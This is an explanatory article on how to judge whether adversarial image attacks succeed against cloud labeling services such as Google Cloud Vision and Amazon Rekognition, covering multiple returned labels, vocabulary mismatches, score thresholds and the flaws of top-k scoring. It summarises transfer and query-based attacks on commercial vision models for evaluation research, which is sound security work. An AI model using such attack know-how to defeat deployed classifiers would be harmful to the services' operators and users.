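# Measuring the success of adversarial attacks on cloud image-label APIs: multiple returned labels and mismatched classes

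## How attacks on cloud image-labeling services are tested

Cloud image-labeling services, such as Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud), are commercial systems that take an image over the internet and return a list of labels describing it, each with a score. Customers use the service through an application programming interface (API) and never see the model behind it. Security researchers test these APIs with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, usually so that people barely notice, to make a model answer wrongly. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of altered images on which the attack worked. To calculate it, they must first judge whether the attack worked on each image, even though the service returns a list of labels and the test set gives only one correct class per image.

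Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, altered a photograph of skiers to try to make Google Cloud Vision return "dog". The service had given the original several skiing labels, including "skiing" and "ski". They chose "dog" arbitrarily, and it was not among the labels returned for the original. The altered picture still looked like skiers, but the service returned Dog (91%), Dog Like Mammal (87%), Snow (84%), Arctic (70%), Winter (67%), Ice (65%), Fun (60%), Freezing (60%) and Glacial Landform (50%).

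The attack clearly succeeded if its aim was to make the service return "dog". If the aim was only to make the service wrong, the result is less clear, because the skiing labels are gone but "snow", "winter" and "ice" all describe the photograph accurately. The same nine labels would count as a success if the test set classes the picture as "ski", but as a failure if it classes the picture as "snow".

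### The basic terms

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) uses handwritten digits as its running example. The model computes a probability for each of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, not its training. In the image case NIST describes, people still recognize the altered picture as a member of its original class. Testers can therefore keep treating that class as the right answer when they measure whether an attack succeeded.

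Perturbation size is the distance between the altered image and the original. Testers set a limit on it in advance, usually written ε. A success rate is hard to interpret without ε, because a large enough change will defeat any model. The two common distances are the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the skiers, ε was 0.1 in ℓ∞, so no pixel value changed by more than a tenth of its range. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), a study of attacks on ImageNet models, uses 16/255, about 0.06.

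The size of a change to an image does not alone determine how much it reduces a model's accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, added random noise to 100 photographs that five models had all classified correctly. With noise about as large as their adversarial changes, every model still classified more than 66% correctly. On adversarial examples built using one model, the other four models' accuracy was between 5% and 39%.

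An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this condition as F(x*) ≠ y, where F is the model, x* is the altered image and y is the correct class. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, the target class. Ilyas and colleagues count a targeted attack as a failure if the model picks any other class, even a wrong one, so a targeted attack is strictly harder than an untargeted one.

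There are two broad ways to attack a model whose workings are hidden. In a transfer attack, the tester builds the adversarial example on a local model, called a surrogate, and hopes that the hidden model makes a similar mistake. In a query-based attack, the tester sends many images to the hidden model itself and adjusts the alteration according to the responses. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes query-based attacks as more powerful and transfer attacks as stealthier and cheaper. In laboratory tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median query-based attack took 11,550 queries when the model gave a probability for every class, and 2.7 million when it gave only the top label. A query-based attack needs a built-in success test to determine when to stop, while in a transfer attack the tester can judge success after all the responses are in.

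Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class ranks first. Top-k accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the k highest-scored, with k most often five. The ImageNet challenge, a long-running contest with 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs, allowed five guesses because each picture carried only one label, even if it showed several objects. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that labeling every object in every picture would have cost too much. A picture labeled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and with five guesses, a model that ranks the apple first can still get credit for the strawberry.

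The choice of k in top-k accuracy changes how strong an attack looks. In 2016 experiments by Liu and colleagues, ResNet-101 had a top-1 accuracy of 13% but a top-5 accuracy of 43% on adversarial examples built on ResNet-152, a closely related network.

### Why success is easy to judge in the laboratory

In a typical laboratory test, the tester alters some ImageNet photographs, feeds them to a model trained on ImageNet, and counts how often the top class is no longer the correct one. Hardly anyone disputes the count, because each photograph has exactly one correct class and the model picks from the same class list that the test set uses. Mao and colleagues note that the surrogate and target models in a transfer attack typically share a label set too. The target model also scores every class, so the tester can see where the correct class and the target class rank even when neither comes first.

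Testers can remove most of the remaining doubt before they start. Liu and colleagues kept only images that all their models classified correctly, because a mistake on an image that a model never got right is no evidence about the attack. They also chose each target class by hand so that its meaning was far from that of the correct class. Testers can then count successes mechanically. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* defines its "fooling rate" as the share of adversarial examples that deceive the target model, which is clear in this setting without a definition of "deceive".

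Even in ImageNet, assigning one correct class to each picture is a convention. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. Top-1 accuracy treats the answer "barn" as an error, and missing labels of this kind explain up to 60% of model errors on ImageNet. An attack that changed the answer from "ox" to "barn" would count as a success even though the new answer is also correct. This probably does limited harm when researchers compare attacks, since every attack is scored against the same labels.

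### Hosted models trained on the tester's own classes

Some early attacks on commercial cloud platforms were tested in conditions similar to a laboratory's. MetaMind, an online deep learning service, let users upload a labeled dataset and query a hosted model trained on it. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. After 36 hours, they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. It returned one class label per image, and they could not see its design or parameters. They then used a surrogate model to alter the 10,000 images in MNIST's test set, with ε set to 0.3, and the hosted model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

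Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also tested attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training set to Amazon Machine Learning, which trained a classifier that labeled 92.17% of the unaltered test digits correctly. Amazon also offered confidence values, but they used only the output label. They again measured success as the share of 10,000 altered digits that the hosted model misclassified, which was 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google's Prediction API after 800 queries to train the surrogate model.

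The researchers knew nothing about the inside of these models, but they had supplied all the labels. Every response had to use one of those labels, and only one was correct for each image, so "misclassified" meant the same thing as in the laboratory. Papernot and colleagues could also tabulate which digits were mistaken for which. At ε = 0.25, the MetaMind model classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. Amazon's model already got about 8% of the unaltered digits wrong, so a small part of its 96.19% misclassification rate may not be due to the attack.

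These figures provide no evidence about ready-made labeling services, even those from the same companies. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Google's Prediction API was a tool for training on the user's own data, whereas Google Cloud Vision is already trained on Google's data. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2016 when they attacked Clarifai, a commercial image classification service. They wrote that the attacker in earlier cloud tests controlled both the training set and the test set, but that they did not know Clarifai's training data, model or even its list of labels.

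### Two problems with ready-made services

Mao and colleagues sent an image of a zero to AWS Rekognition, which returned Text (97.2%), Number (96.5%) and Symbol (96.5%). All three labels are correct, but none is "zero". A tester who required the label to match the digit, as on MNIST, would record an error even though nobody had attacked the image.

Mao and colleagues named two difficulties. One, the multiple returns problem, is that the service returns several labels, many of them valid, while the test set has only one correct class per image. In slides from April 2022, they illustrate it with an image whose correct class is "keyboard" and a response of cat (91%), computer keyboard (89%) and computer monitor (80%). Under top-1 accuracy, that response counts as wrong, though every label in it may be right.

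The class inconsistency problem is that a service's labels do not correspond one to one with the test set's classes. A label can be narrower than the class ("gun" or "knife" for weapon), broader ("sports" for baseball), or another name for the same thing, such as the Chinese word for microphone. Services also use different vocabularies, so a tester who has matched the classes to Google's labels has to match them again for Baidu's.

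The paper uses different names for the same things. "Class inconsistency problem" appears in the introduction, but "label inconsistency problem" appears in the list of contributions and the metrics section. Likewise, "multiple returns" becomes "multiple predictions".

Multiple returns and class inconsistency are separate problems that need different remedies. A service that returned ten labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have only the first problem, while one that returned a single label from a private vocabulary would have only the second. Real services tend to have both. Ilyas and colleagues encountered them with Google's service in 2018, though they did not name them. They could not get a full list of the labels, the length of the response varied from image to image, and the scores did not seem to be probabilities.

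### What the tester has to decide

Liu and colleagues settled these questions by eye in their Clarifai test, using what they call "a subjective measure". Some of the calls look easy. A viaduct altered towards "window screen" came back as window, wall, old, decoration and design. A dogsled altered towards "rose hip" came back as cherry, branch, fruit, food and season, and two careful people could disagree about whether that is close enough. Even the unaltered pictures needed some charity. For a mongoose the paper prints the labels fox, rodent, predator, fur and park, yet the researchers judged the responses to all 100 originals correct. (The paper prints only five labels per image, the rarest first, so a better one may have stood further down the list.)

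For anyone else to repeat or check such a test, the tester has to write down several choices:

- Which returned labels count as each test-set class. Somebody must rule on whether "sports" will do for baseball, and must do so separately for each service. Mao and colleagues record their rulings in what they call an equivalence dictionary.
- How low a score can fall before a label stops counting. Services attach scores in different ways, so one confidence cut-off may not suit them all.
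- What success is. The original class may have vanished from the response, the target class may have appeared in it, or the correct class may merely have lost first place. One response can contain both the original class and the target class, so an attack can succeed by one rule and fail by another.
- Where the target class comes from. Ilyas and colleagues chose "dog" beforehand. Mao and colleagues take whatever class the surrogate assigns to the altered image, which lets them score every adversarial example both ways.
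- Which images to include, and what to compare the result with.

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how returned labels are matched to the test set's classes than on the attack itself. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports the share of unaltered images that four Chinese services classified correctly: 81.3% for Alibaba, 64.3% for Huawei, 48.5% for Baidu and 47.0% for Tencent. After alteration by an older attack, MI-FGSM, Tencent's figure fell to 24.7%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give the attack a 75.3% success rate, even though 53.0% of the images were already counted as wrong before the attack. Tencent's 47.0% doesn't establish that its model is poor at recognizing things, since a strict matching rule could produce the same number.

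## What the services return

Before matching labels to classes, a tester needs to know what a response contains and what the service may have left out. Formats differ by company, and the table compares four of them, based on AWS's *DetectLabels*, Google Cloud's guide to detecting labels, Microsoft Azure's *Image tagging* and Baidu's documentation for its general object and scene recognition call.

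| Service | Score range | Broader labels | Language | Default minimum score | Default maximum number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 to 100 | Every ancestor, as a label of its own | English in AWS's examples | 55 | 1,000, also the upper limit |
| Google Cloud Vision | 0 to 1 | None | English only | No figure | 10 |
| Azure | 0 to 1 | None | English in Azure's example | No figure | No figure |
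| Baidu | 0 to 1 | One upper-level label, in a separate field | Chinese | No figure | No figure |

"No figure" means that the documentation gives no limit, though the service may still have one. The different score ranges alone can cause mistakes in a script that handles several services. A cut-off of 0.5 is halfway up Google's scale but only half a percent on Amazon's.

Alibaba Cloud's *Image tagging* gives sample code that calls TaggingImage and prints the whole response, without setting a minimum score or a maximum number of labels. Mao and colleagues found that Alibaba and Baidu give low scores to many of the labels they return, whereas Google and Amazon return mostly high scores. Amazon's default settings could explain much of its result, since they exclude labels scoring below 55% unless the tester lowers the minimum.

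### Amazon: several labels for one object

Amazon arranges its labels in a hierarchy and returns all the ancestors of each label it detects. For a car, it returns Car, Vehicle and Transportation as separate labels. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Announces More Accurate Object and Scene Detection* (2018), the parents of Dog are Mammal, Canine and Animal. In AWS's example of a picture of a tulip, the service returns flower, plant and tulip, all with a score of 99.0562.

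A tie to four decimal places suggests that the model computed one score and copied it to the broader labels. In a similar example from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Labels adds 600 new labels, including landmarks*, Brooklyn Bridge, Bridge and Landmark all score 95.6. AWS doesn't explain the ties, but a tester should probably treat a group of tied labels as one piece of evidence. The order of tied labels also carries no information, which is a problem for any success measure based on rank.

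Because the labels form a hierarchy, an attack may remove only the most specific one. If an altered image of a tulip loses the label "tulip" but keeps "flower" and "plant", the response is less specific but still correct. Whether this counts as a success depends on which labels the tester accepts for the class.

Amazon also returns aliases, which are other names for the same label. Until an update in November 2022, Cell Phone and Mobile Phone were separate entries in the main list. Now Cell Phone appears only in the alias field of Mobile Phone. A script that searches the main list for "Cell Phone" would miss every phone, even in unaltered images. AWS's *イメージ内のラベルの検出* ("Detecting labels in an image") includes a short program that copies aliases back into the main list, each with the score of its primary label.

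Aliases are not always true synonyms. In AWS's examples, Kangaroo has the alias Wallaby, and Sunset has the aliases Dusk and Dawn. ImageNet has a wallaby class, so a tester who accepts aliases automatically would count the label Kangaroo as correct for a wallaby image. That may be reasonable, but the tester should decide it deliberately.

The same update added 40 categories, such as "Animals and Pets", which are too broad for matching. A bicycle, for instance, falls under "Hobbies and Interests".

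### Google: identifiers and two kinds of score

Google Cloud's documented example is a photograph of a street. The response has five labels:

- Street (0.873)
- Snapshot (0.852)
- Town (0.848)
- Night (0.804)
- Alley (0.713)

All five are plausible. "Snapshot" describes the photograph itself and "Night" describes the time of day, whereas ImageNet classes usually name objects.

Each label has a name and an identifier, called a "mid". The identifier for Street, for example, is /m/01c8br. Identifiers stay the same across languages, and some match entries in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. Testers who compare identifiers rather than names avoid problems with spelling, capital letters and translation. They can also look up the identifiers in Open Images, a public Google dataset of about nine million images that uses them for its classes.

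Google returns two numbers for each label. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* defines "score" as the overall score of the result and "topicality" as the relevance of the label to the image. For example, "tower" is likely to be more relevant to a picture of the Eiffel Tower than to one with a tall building in the distance, even if the model's confidence that a tower is present is the same for both. An attack could in principle lower one number and not the other, but in the street example the two are identical to the last digit for all five labels.

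A third field, "confidence", was meant to measure how likely the labeled thing is to be in the picture. Google has deprecated it in favor of "score". Researchers who report a "confidence" from Google should say which field they read.

### Azure and Baidu: no hierarchy, or a partial one

Azure calls its labels tags and does not organize them into a taxonomy. In Azure's example, the response for a picture of a blue house with a front yard has 23 tags. They include building, property, home, house, real estate, cottage and farmhouse, with scores from 0.899 to 0.989. Amazon's response shows that a car is a vehicle, but Azure's does not link its tags, so somebody has to decide by hand that "cottage" and "farmhouse" are kinds of house.

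Baidu returns each label as a Chinese keyword with a score and, in a field called "root", an upper-level label. Baidu's example is a portrait of the actress Yui Aragaki:

| Keyword, in translation | Score | Upper-level label, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Yui Aragaki | 0.968 | Public figure |
| Hair | 0.716 | Person, close-up |
| Scarf | 0.421 | Goods, clothing |
| Zip | 0.223 | Goods, hardware |
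| Neck warmer | 0.028 | Goods, clothing |

The upper-level label never appears as a separate keyword, so a tester who reads only the keywords will miss it. Some tags, including some for coins, anime, tobacco and alcohol, have no upper-level label. The upper-level labels mix subject matter with shop departments, so they are only a rough guide to which keywords belong together.

Anyone who works from ImageNet's English class names also has to judge how to translate Baidu's Chinese keywords. The last keyword in the example, 脖套, could be "neck warmer", "neck gaiter" or "snood" in English. A tester who translates the keywords automatically and looks for exact matches could count a correct label as wrong.

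### Scores that do not sum to one

In a typical laboratory classifier, the scores are probabilities over a fixed list of classes, so they sum to one. If an attack raises the probability of "dog" to 0.91, all the other classes, including the correct one, share the remaining 0.09.

None of the general labeling services returns scores that sum to 1 in its documented example. Azure's 23 scores for the house sum to about 21.4, Google's five for the street to 4.09 and Baidu's five for the portrait to 2.36. The companies do not describe how they compute the scores, but these totals suggest that the model scores each label more or less separately. This makes sense for a labeling product, since one picture can show grass, sky and a house.

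Baidu also offers specialized calls, and some of these return scores that look like a laboratory classifier's. In one example of its animal recognition call, the top score is 0.994 for a pronghorn, and all six scores sum to 0.995. In another, the scores for five kinds of monkey and a gibbon sum to 0.907. A paper that reports an attack on "Baidu" should specify which call the researchers tested, because a score of 0.4 means something different for each call.

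For the general calls, a high score for the target class doesn't rule out a high score for the original class, so the tester has to check both. When Ilyas and colleagues got "dog" at 91% for their altered image of skiers, "skiing" could in principle have stayed at 90%.

### How large the vocabularies are

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are few compared with the labels of any service that has an official or estimated count. Amazon's labels are the easiest to check, because customers can download the full list or search it in the Rekognition console (AWS, 2021). In November 2022, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds new pre-trained labels, and introduces color detection* (2022) reported 600 new labels and better accuracy for over 2,000 existing ones, which implies a total of at least 2,600. A Packt book gives a similar figure, over 2,500. Azure gives only "thousands". Neither Baidu's documentation for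 its general call nor Alibaba Cloud's page of sample code gives a total.

Google does not publish its list of labels. Mathew (2023), in *Google Cloud Vision API Class List*, tried to reconstruct it for Nyckel, a company that sells a competing image classifier. Mathew sent more than 400,000 images from the web to Google's service and recorded every distinct label. He was still finding new labels when he stopped, after spending several hundred dollars.

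Mathew's list includes "Accipitriformes" (an order of birds of prey), "Khinkali" (a Georgian dumpling) and "Chevrolet Corvair", but not "car", "sedan" or "SUV". The absence of "car" is surprising, given how many photographs on the web show one. It may reflect how Mathew collected the labels. The post doesn't give the number of results requested per image, and with Google's default of ten, a common label that usually ranks low could be missed. A tester who needs "car" can check whether Google returns it by sending a few pictures of cars.

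Google's own Open Images dataset suggests how large the Cloud Vision vocabulary may be. Every image in version 6 has automatic labels from a model "similar to Google Cloud Vision API", and these labels cover 15,387 classes. A vocabulary of about that size would be some 15 times as large as ImageNet's. This estimate is rough at best, because the "similar" model could differ greatly from the commercial service.

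Mao and colleagues give a much larger number in a footnote. They write that Google shares an open dataset "consisting of about 60M labels", citing Open Images, to support their point that cloud models have far more labels than academic test sets. A reader could easily take the figure to mean 60 million different labels.

The figure of 60 million almost certainly counts annotations. Open Images version 6 has 59.9 million image-level labels, spread over 19,957 classes. Each label records a person's verdict on whether a class is present in an image, so a thousand photographs labeled "tree" add a thousand to the total. About 38.6 million of the labels are negative, meaning that somebody confirmed the class was absent. Taking 60 million as the number of classes would overstate it by a factor of about 3,000.

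Mao and colleagues' underlying point still holds, since 19,957 classes is about 20 times ImageNet's 1,000. *Open Images V7* (Benenson, 2022) describes the dataset's growth from 6,000 categories in 2016 to more than 20,000, and Open Images lists 20,638 classes for version 7. None of these figures is a count of the labels Google Cloud Vision can return.

When a service has a large vocabulary, its correct labels are more likely to be words that the test set lacks. The service may still have no label for some classes, even in a small test set.

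### Why a missing label does not mean a score of zero

A label may be missing from a response because its score was too low, because the list was full, or because the service has no such label. A tester who records every missing label as a zero treats these cases the same.

By default, Amazon returns only labels that score at least 55%. If "tulip" scores 56% on the original photograph and 54% on the altered one, the label disappears, although its score has fallen by only two percentage points. The response for the altered image would be the same if the score had fallen from 99% to 5%, so the tester can conclude only that "tulip" scored below 55% on that image.

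A tester who copies sample code can raise this minimum without noticing. AWS's example request sets a minimum of 75% and a maximum of ten labels. Its example response for a picture of a lighthouse lists lighthouse at 98.4629, rock at 79.2097 and sea at 75.061. With a 75% minimum, lowering the score for sea by a tenth of a point could remove that label from the response.

A limit on the number of labels returned can make a label disappear even if its score hasn't changed. Suppose Google returns its default of ten labels for a photograph, and the correct one is last with a score of 0.72. The altered image gains a new label with a score of 0.75, and everything else stays the same. The correct label is now eleventh, so Google no longer returns it. A tester might count its absence as a success for the attack, but a request for 20 results would still have returned it at 0.72.

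Google's default limit of ten could often leave out labels that the model found. The automatic labels in Open Images version 6 average about 18 per image (167.6 million labels on 9.2 million images). Google Cloud Vision may use stricter settings than the model behind those labels, but if it finds nearly as many, a limit of ten would cut off a good part of the list. Amazon's default limit of 1,000 is unlikely to matter, but a limit of ten would, especially as a single dog can account for four labels.

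Google's street example could be incomplete. Google Cloud's guide also has a ready-made request for the same photograph that sets the maximum to five labels. The printed response has exactly five, so a sixth may have ranked just below "Alley".

A tester can still work out an upper bound on a missing label's score if the service has that label and returns its highest-scoring labels first. If the list is shorter than the maximum length, the missing label scored below the minimum score. If the list is full, the missing label scored no higher than the last label shown. For the street photograph, assuming a limit of five labels, "car" could have scored anything up to 0.713.

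The remedy is to request as many labels as the service will return, by setting Amazon's minimum confidence to 0 and its maximum number of labels to 1,000, and by raising Google's maximum well above ten. The tester can then apply a confidence cut-off to the saved responses and change it later without paying for new queries. If Amazon's minimum is left at 55%, a cut-off of 50% has no effect because the service has already removed every label below 55%.

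Testers should use the same settings for the original and altered images, save the full responses and publish the settings with the results.

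## Why top-1 and top-k accuracy misjudge an attack

A tester who has saved the full responses can score them most easily with top-1 and top-k accuracy, the measures that ImageNet researchers already use. Mao and colleagues argue that these measures do not suit cloud services, and they give two responses from Amazon Rekognition as examples.

The image of a zero was labeled Text, Number and Symbol. A picture of a baseball was labeled Sports (91.7%), Sphere (86.7%) and Baseball (78.9%). None of the six labels is wrong, since a baseball, for example, is also a sphere and is used to play a sport.

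If the test-set class is "baseball", top-1 accuracy counts the baseball response as an error because "Sports" comes first. Top-2 accuracy also counts it as an error, but top-3 accuracy counts it as correct. The response to the zero is an error for every k, since none of its labels is "zero".

Mao and colleagues use the baseball example to show that a correct label can have a fairly high score and still miss the top k. In this case, the label misses only if k is 1 or 2, so the example doesn't count against the k of 5 that ImageNet researchers often use. A better objection to a larger k is that it can hide attacks that worked.

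Amazon may have no label for the digit zero, or it may have one and have failed to detect the digit. Mao and colleagues lean towards the second explanation elsewhere in the paper, where they use the same picture to argue that cloud models may not give meaningful output for very low-resolution images. A tester could check by searching Amazon's list of labels. If the label does not exist, no picture of a zero can count as correct, and an attack on zeros would have a 100% success rate even on unaltered images.

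### False successes and false failures

A tester who relies on ranks can define success in two ways. Under a "changed first label" rule, the attack succeeds if the altered image's first label differs from the original's. Under a top-3 rule, it succeeds if the correct class is no longer among the three highest-scored labels. The table applies both rules to four invented changes to the baseball response.

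| Response to the altered image | Changed first label | Top-3 | What happened to "Baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere 89.0, Sports 88.0, Baseball 78.9 | Success | Failure | Nothing |
| Sports 91.7, Sphere 86.7, Ball 80.0, Baseball 78.9 | Failure | Success | Same score, now fourth |
| Sports 91.7, Sphere 86.7 | Failure | Success | No longer returned |
| Sports 91.7, Baseball 56.0 | Failure | Failure | Lost 22.9 points, now second |

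The top two rows each show a false success under one of the rules. In the top row, Sports and Sphere have swapped places. Every label is still correct, and the two were only five points apart, so a small change may be enough to swap them. In the second row, the service has returned one more correct label, which pushes "Baseball" out of the top three even though its score is the same as before.

The third row shows a false failure. The service no longer returns "Baseball", but "Sports" is still first, so a tester who looks only at the first label would report that the attack failed.

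The same thing can happen with AWS's tulip if an attack removes "tulip" and leaves "flower" in first place. A customer who uses the service to sort tulips from roses would consider that attack successful.

The last row is less clear-cut. The API still returns "Baseball", so calling the attack a failure is defensible. But the label's score has fallen by more than a quarter, while its rank has improved because "Sphere" disappeared. Rank is therefore a poor guide to how close an attack came to working.

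Top-1 accuracy can also misjudge targeted attacks. When Ilyas and colleagues altered a picture of skiers, "dog" came first at 91%, and the highest-scoring snow-related label was "snow" at 84%. If "snow" had stayed at 92%, a top-1 rule would have counted the attack as a failure, even though the service would have been just as confident in "dog".

False successes raise the measured success rate and false failures lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Which effect is larger depends on the service, the images and the attack.

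### Changing k does not help

Suppose the correct label has rank r in the response to the original image. A top-k rule counts that response as correct only if k is at least r. If the attack doesn't change the label's own score, it must then raise k − r + 1 lower-ranked labels above it to succeed under this rule.

For the baseball, r is 3, so one new label ranked above it is enough to push it out of the top 3. Pushing it out of the top 5 takes three new labels, and out of the top 10 takes eight. When an image's correct label ranks first, even k = 3 requires three new labels. How strict a given k is therefore depends on how many true labels outrank the class.

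The right k also varies by service. Amazon returns a label's ancestors, so one dog can take up four ranks, and a top-3 rule might miss everything else in the picture. Setting k to 5 covers all five labels in Google's example response for a street, but less than a quarter of the 23 tags in Azure's example response for a house.

If k is at least as large as the number of labels in the response, top-k accuracy depends only on whether the correct label appears, however low its score. Baidu's response for the portrait of Yui Aragaki has five keywords, and under top-5 the last one, at 0.028, counts as much as the first, at 0.968. An attack could cut the correct label's score from 0.97 to 0.03 and still count as a failure.

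A natural refinement is to let k vary from image to image. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 ImageNet models this way in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They set k to each image's number of valid labels and measured whether the model's top k answers matched those labels.

This works on ImageNet because researchers have already counted the valid labels, at least roughly, for a fixed list of 1,000 classes. For a cloud service, somebody would have to judge each image against a vocabulary of thousands of labels, then repeat the work for the next service. That would give them a full list of correct labels for each image, and they could check the response against it directly, without using ranks.

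Exact name matching causes errors even before we consider ranks. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, using chat models that accept images. They gave each model all 1,000 ImageNet class names and asked it to pick one. The models sometimes answered with a name not on the list, and earlier researchers had marked such answers wrong.

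Under that strict rule, the model LLaVA-OneVision had an accuracy of 43.4% on the original ImageNet labels. When Kisel and colleagues replaced each off-list answer with the class name closest to it in meaning, as judged by a text-comparison model, accuracy rose to 52.7%. GPT-4o gained only one point, from 75.4% to 76.4%. These models had received the class list, but a cloud service doesn't receive the tester's list, so exact matching probably lowers its measured accuracy more.

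### One-label scoring misjudges models even on ImageNet

Researchers who relabeled ImageNet found that scoring against one label per image misjudges ordinary ImageNet models too, even though these models' class names match the dataset's exactly.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues used a varied set of models to suggest labels for the 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally test on. They kept the original label where every model's output matched it. They sent the other 24,889 images to crowd workers, and five people judged whether each suggested label was present in the image.

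The relabeling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the remaining 3,163 images, for which no label survived. A model's top answer then counted as correct if it matched any of the image's accepted labels. ResNet-50, a standard model, scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones. The original ImageNet labels scored only 90.0% by this measure, slightly below the two best individual models.

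In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used expert reviewers instead of crowd workers. Three of the researchers checked every distinct top answer that 72 models gave for 40,683 images, 182,597 answers in all. About half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later test set that four of the researchers had built by closely following ImageNet's method. Of the ImageNet images, 18.2% had more than one correct label.

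In their results, top-1 accuracy understated accuracy on the full set of correct labels by a median of 8.9 points, and top-5 accuracy overstated it by a median of 7.4 points.

Top-1 accuracy is too strict when a picture shows several objects, because it counts a model as wrong for naming any but the labelled one. In one picture labelled "picket fence", a groom, a bow tie and a gown are all more prominent than the fence. Top-5 accuracy is too lenient when several classes are similar. ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a model that cannot tell them apart can list all five and always be right about turtles. An attack that changed the top label from box turtle to mud turtle would therefore probably not lower top-5 accuracy.

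*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) provides evidence that low top-1 scores on images with several objects result from the scoring rather than from the images being harder to classify. Its annotators picked out all the relevant labels for 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports that models' top-1 accuracy was 10% lower on the images with several labels than on those with one. The difference disappeared when any valid label counted as correct.

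#### Longer lists of correct labels are incomplete too

Accuracy can still misjudge a model's answers even when several labels are accepted per image. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers check all 676 apparent mistakes made by a large model that scored 96.3% against the labels from Shankar and colleagues. They concluded that in 298 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear, or the original label was wrong.

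No earlier model had given 221 of the 676 answers, so nobody had judged them. A list of correct labels built from old models' answers will miss some of what a newer model gets right. Commercial services also replace their models, and they have far more labels to choose from.

The panel also found real errors. It rated about 41% of the 378 remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Poor scoring therefore explains much of the apparent error, but not all of it.

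*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough relabeling so far. Seven trained annotators, helped by AI models, labeled the objects that a person notices straight away in every image of the validation set. They found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

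Estimates of the share of ImageNet images with several valid labels vary widely between projects. Volkov and colleagues list four earlier efforts, with figures from 11.0% to 21.6%, and attribute their own higher figure to more exhaustive labeling. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but stopped because the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked. Careful teams disagree on this share even for ImageNet, so nobody is likely to find one k that suits a commercial vocabulary many times larger.

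#### Models not trained on ImageNet lose the most

The most relevant result for attacks on cloud services may be that better labels raised the scores of chat models much more than that of a model trained on ImageNet's own labels. In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, the ImageNet-trained model, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the old labels and 91.4% on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 72.5% to 77.6%, and two other chat models gained between five and just over six points.

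(Kisel and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier reported gains of up to 10.8 points on 625 of the classes. But they counted any answer as correct for the 4.3% of images with no valid class, which inflates the gains somewhat.)

Beyer and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Pictures labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. The researchers calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct answers would score 29.9% on this class, but two of the best models of the time scored 71.1%. Those models had apparently learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labelers tend to use.

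Developers of a commercial service have had little reason to train it to follow ImageNet's labeling conventions. The service is probably more like GPT-5.4 than EVA-02 in this respect, so top-1 scoring would make it look worse than an ImageNet model that recognizes objects equally well. A tester comparing an attack's success on a local model with its success on a service could mistake the service's lower score for weaker security.

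Models' reliance on ImageNet's labeling also makes it easier for attacks to succeed in the laboratory. Top-1 accuracy counts a change from "desktop computer" to "monitor" as a full success, even though the attack may only have disrupted what the model had learned about that labeling.

#### Whether the bias cancels in a comparison

An attack's effect is the difference between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the altered images. If one-label scoring lowered both accuracies by the same amount, the difference would still be right.

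Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 models and found that each one's top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point. They conclude that the well-known drop is largely due to the scoring.

This claim is probably too strong. Their labels for the two test sets came from different annotation projects, and one found several valid labels on 16% of images while the other did on 48%. More generous labeling of ImageNetV2 would shrink the gap by itself. Shankar and colleagues had the same reviewers label both sets and still found a drop of 5 to 8 points for every model.

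Both teams agree, though, that one-label scoring exaggerated the difference, so a tester can't assume that the bias cancels out. An attack test has the advantage that the original and altered images show the same scene and have the same number of valid labels. But the alteration can still change which valid label comes first, and each such change is counted as a false success.

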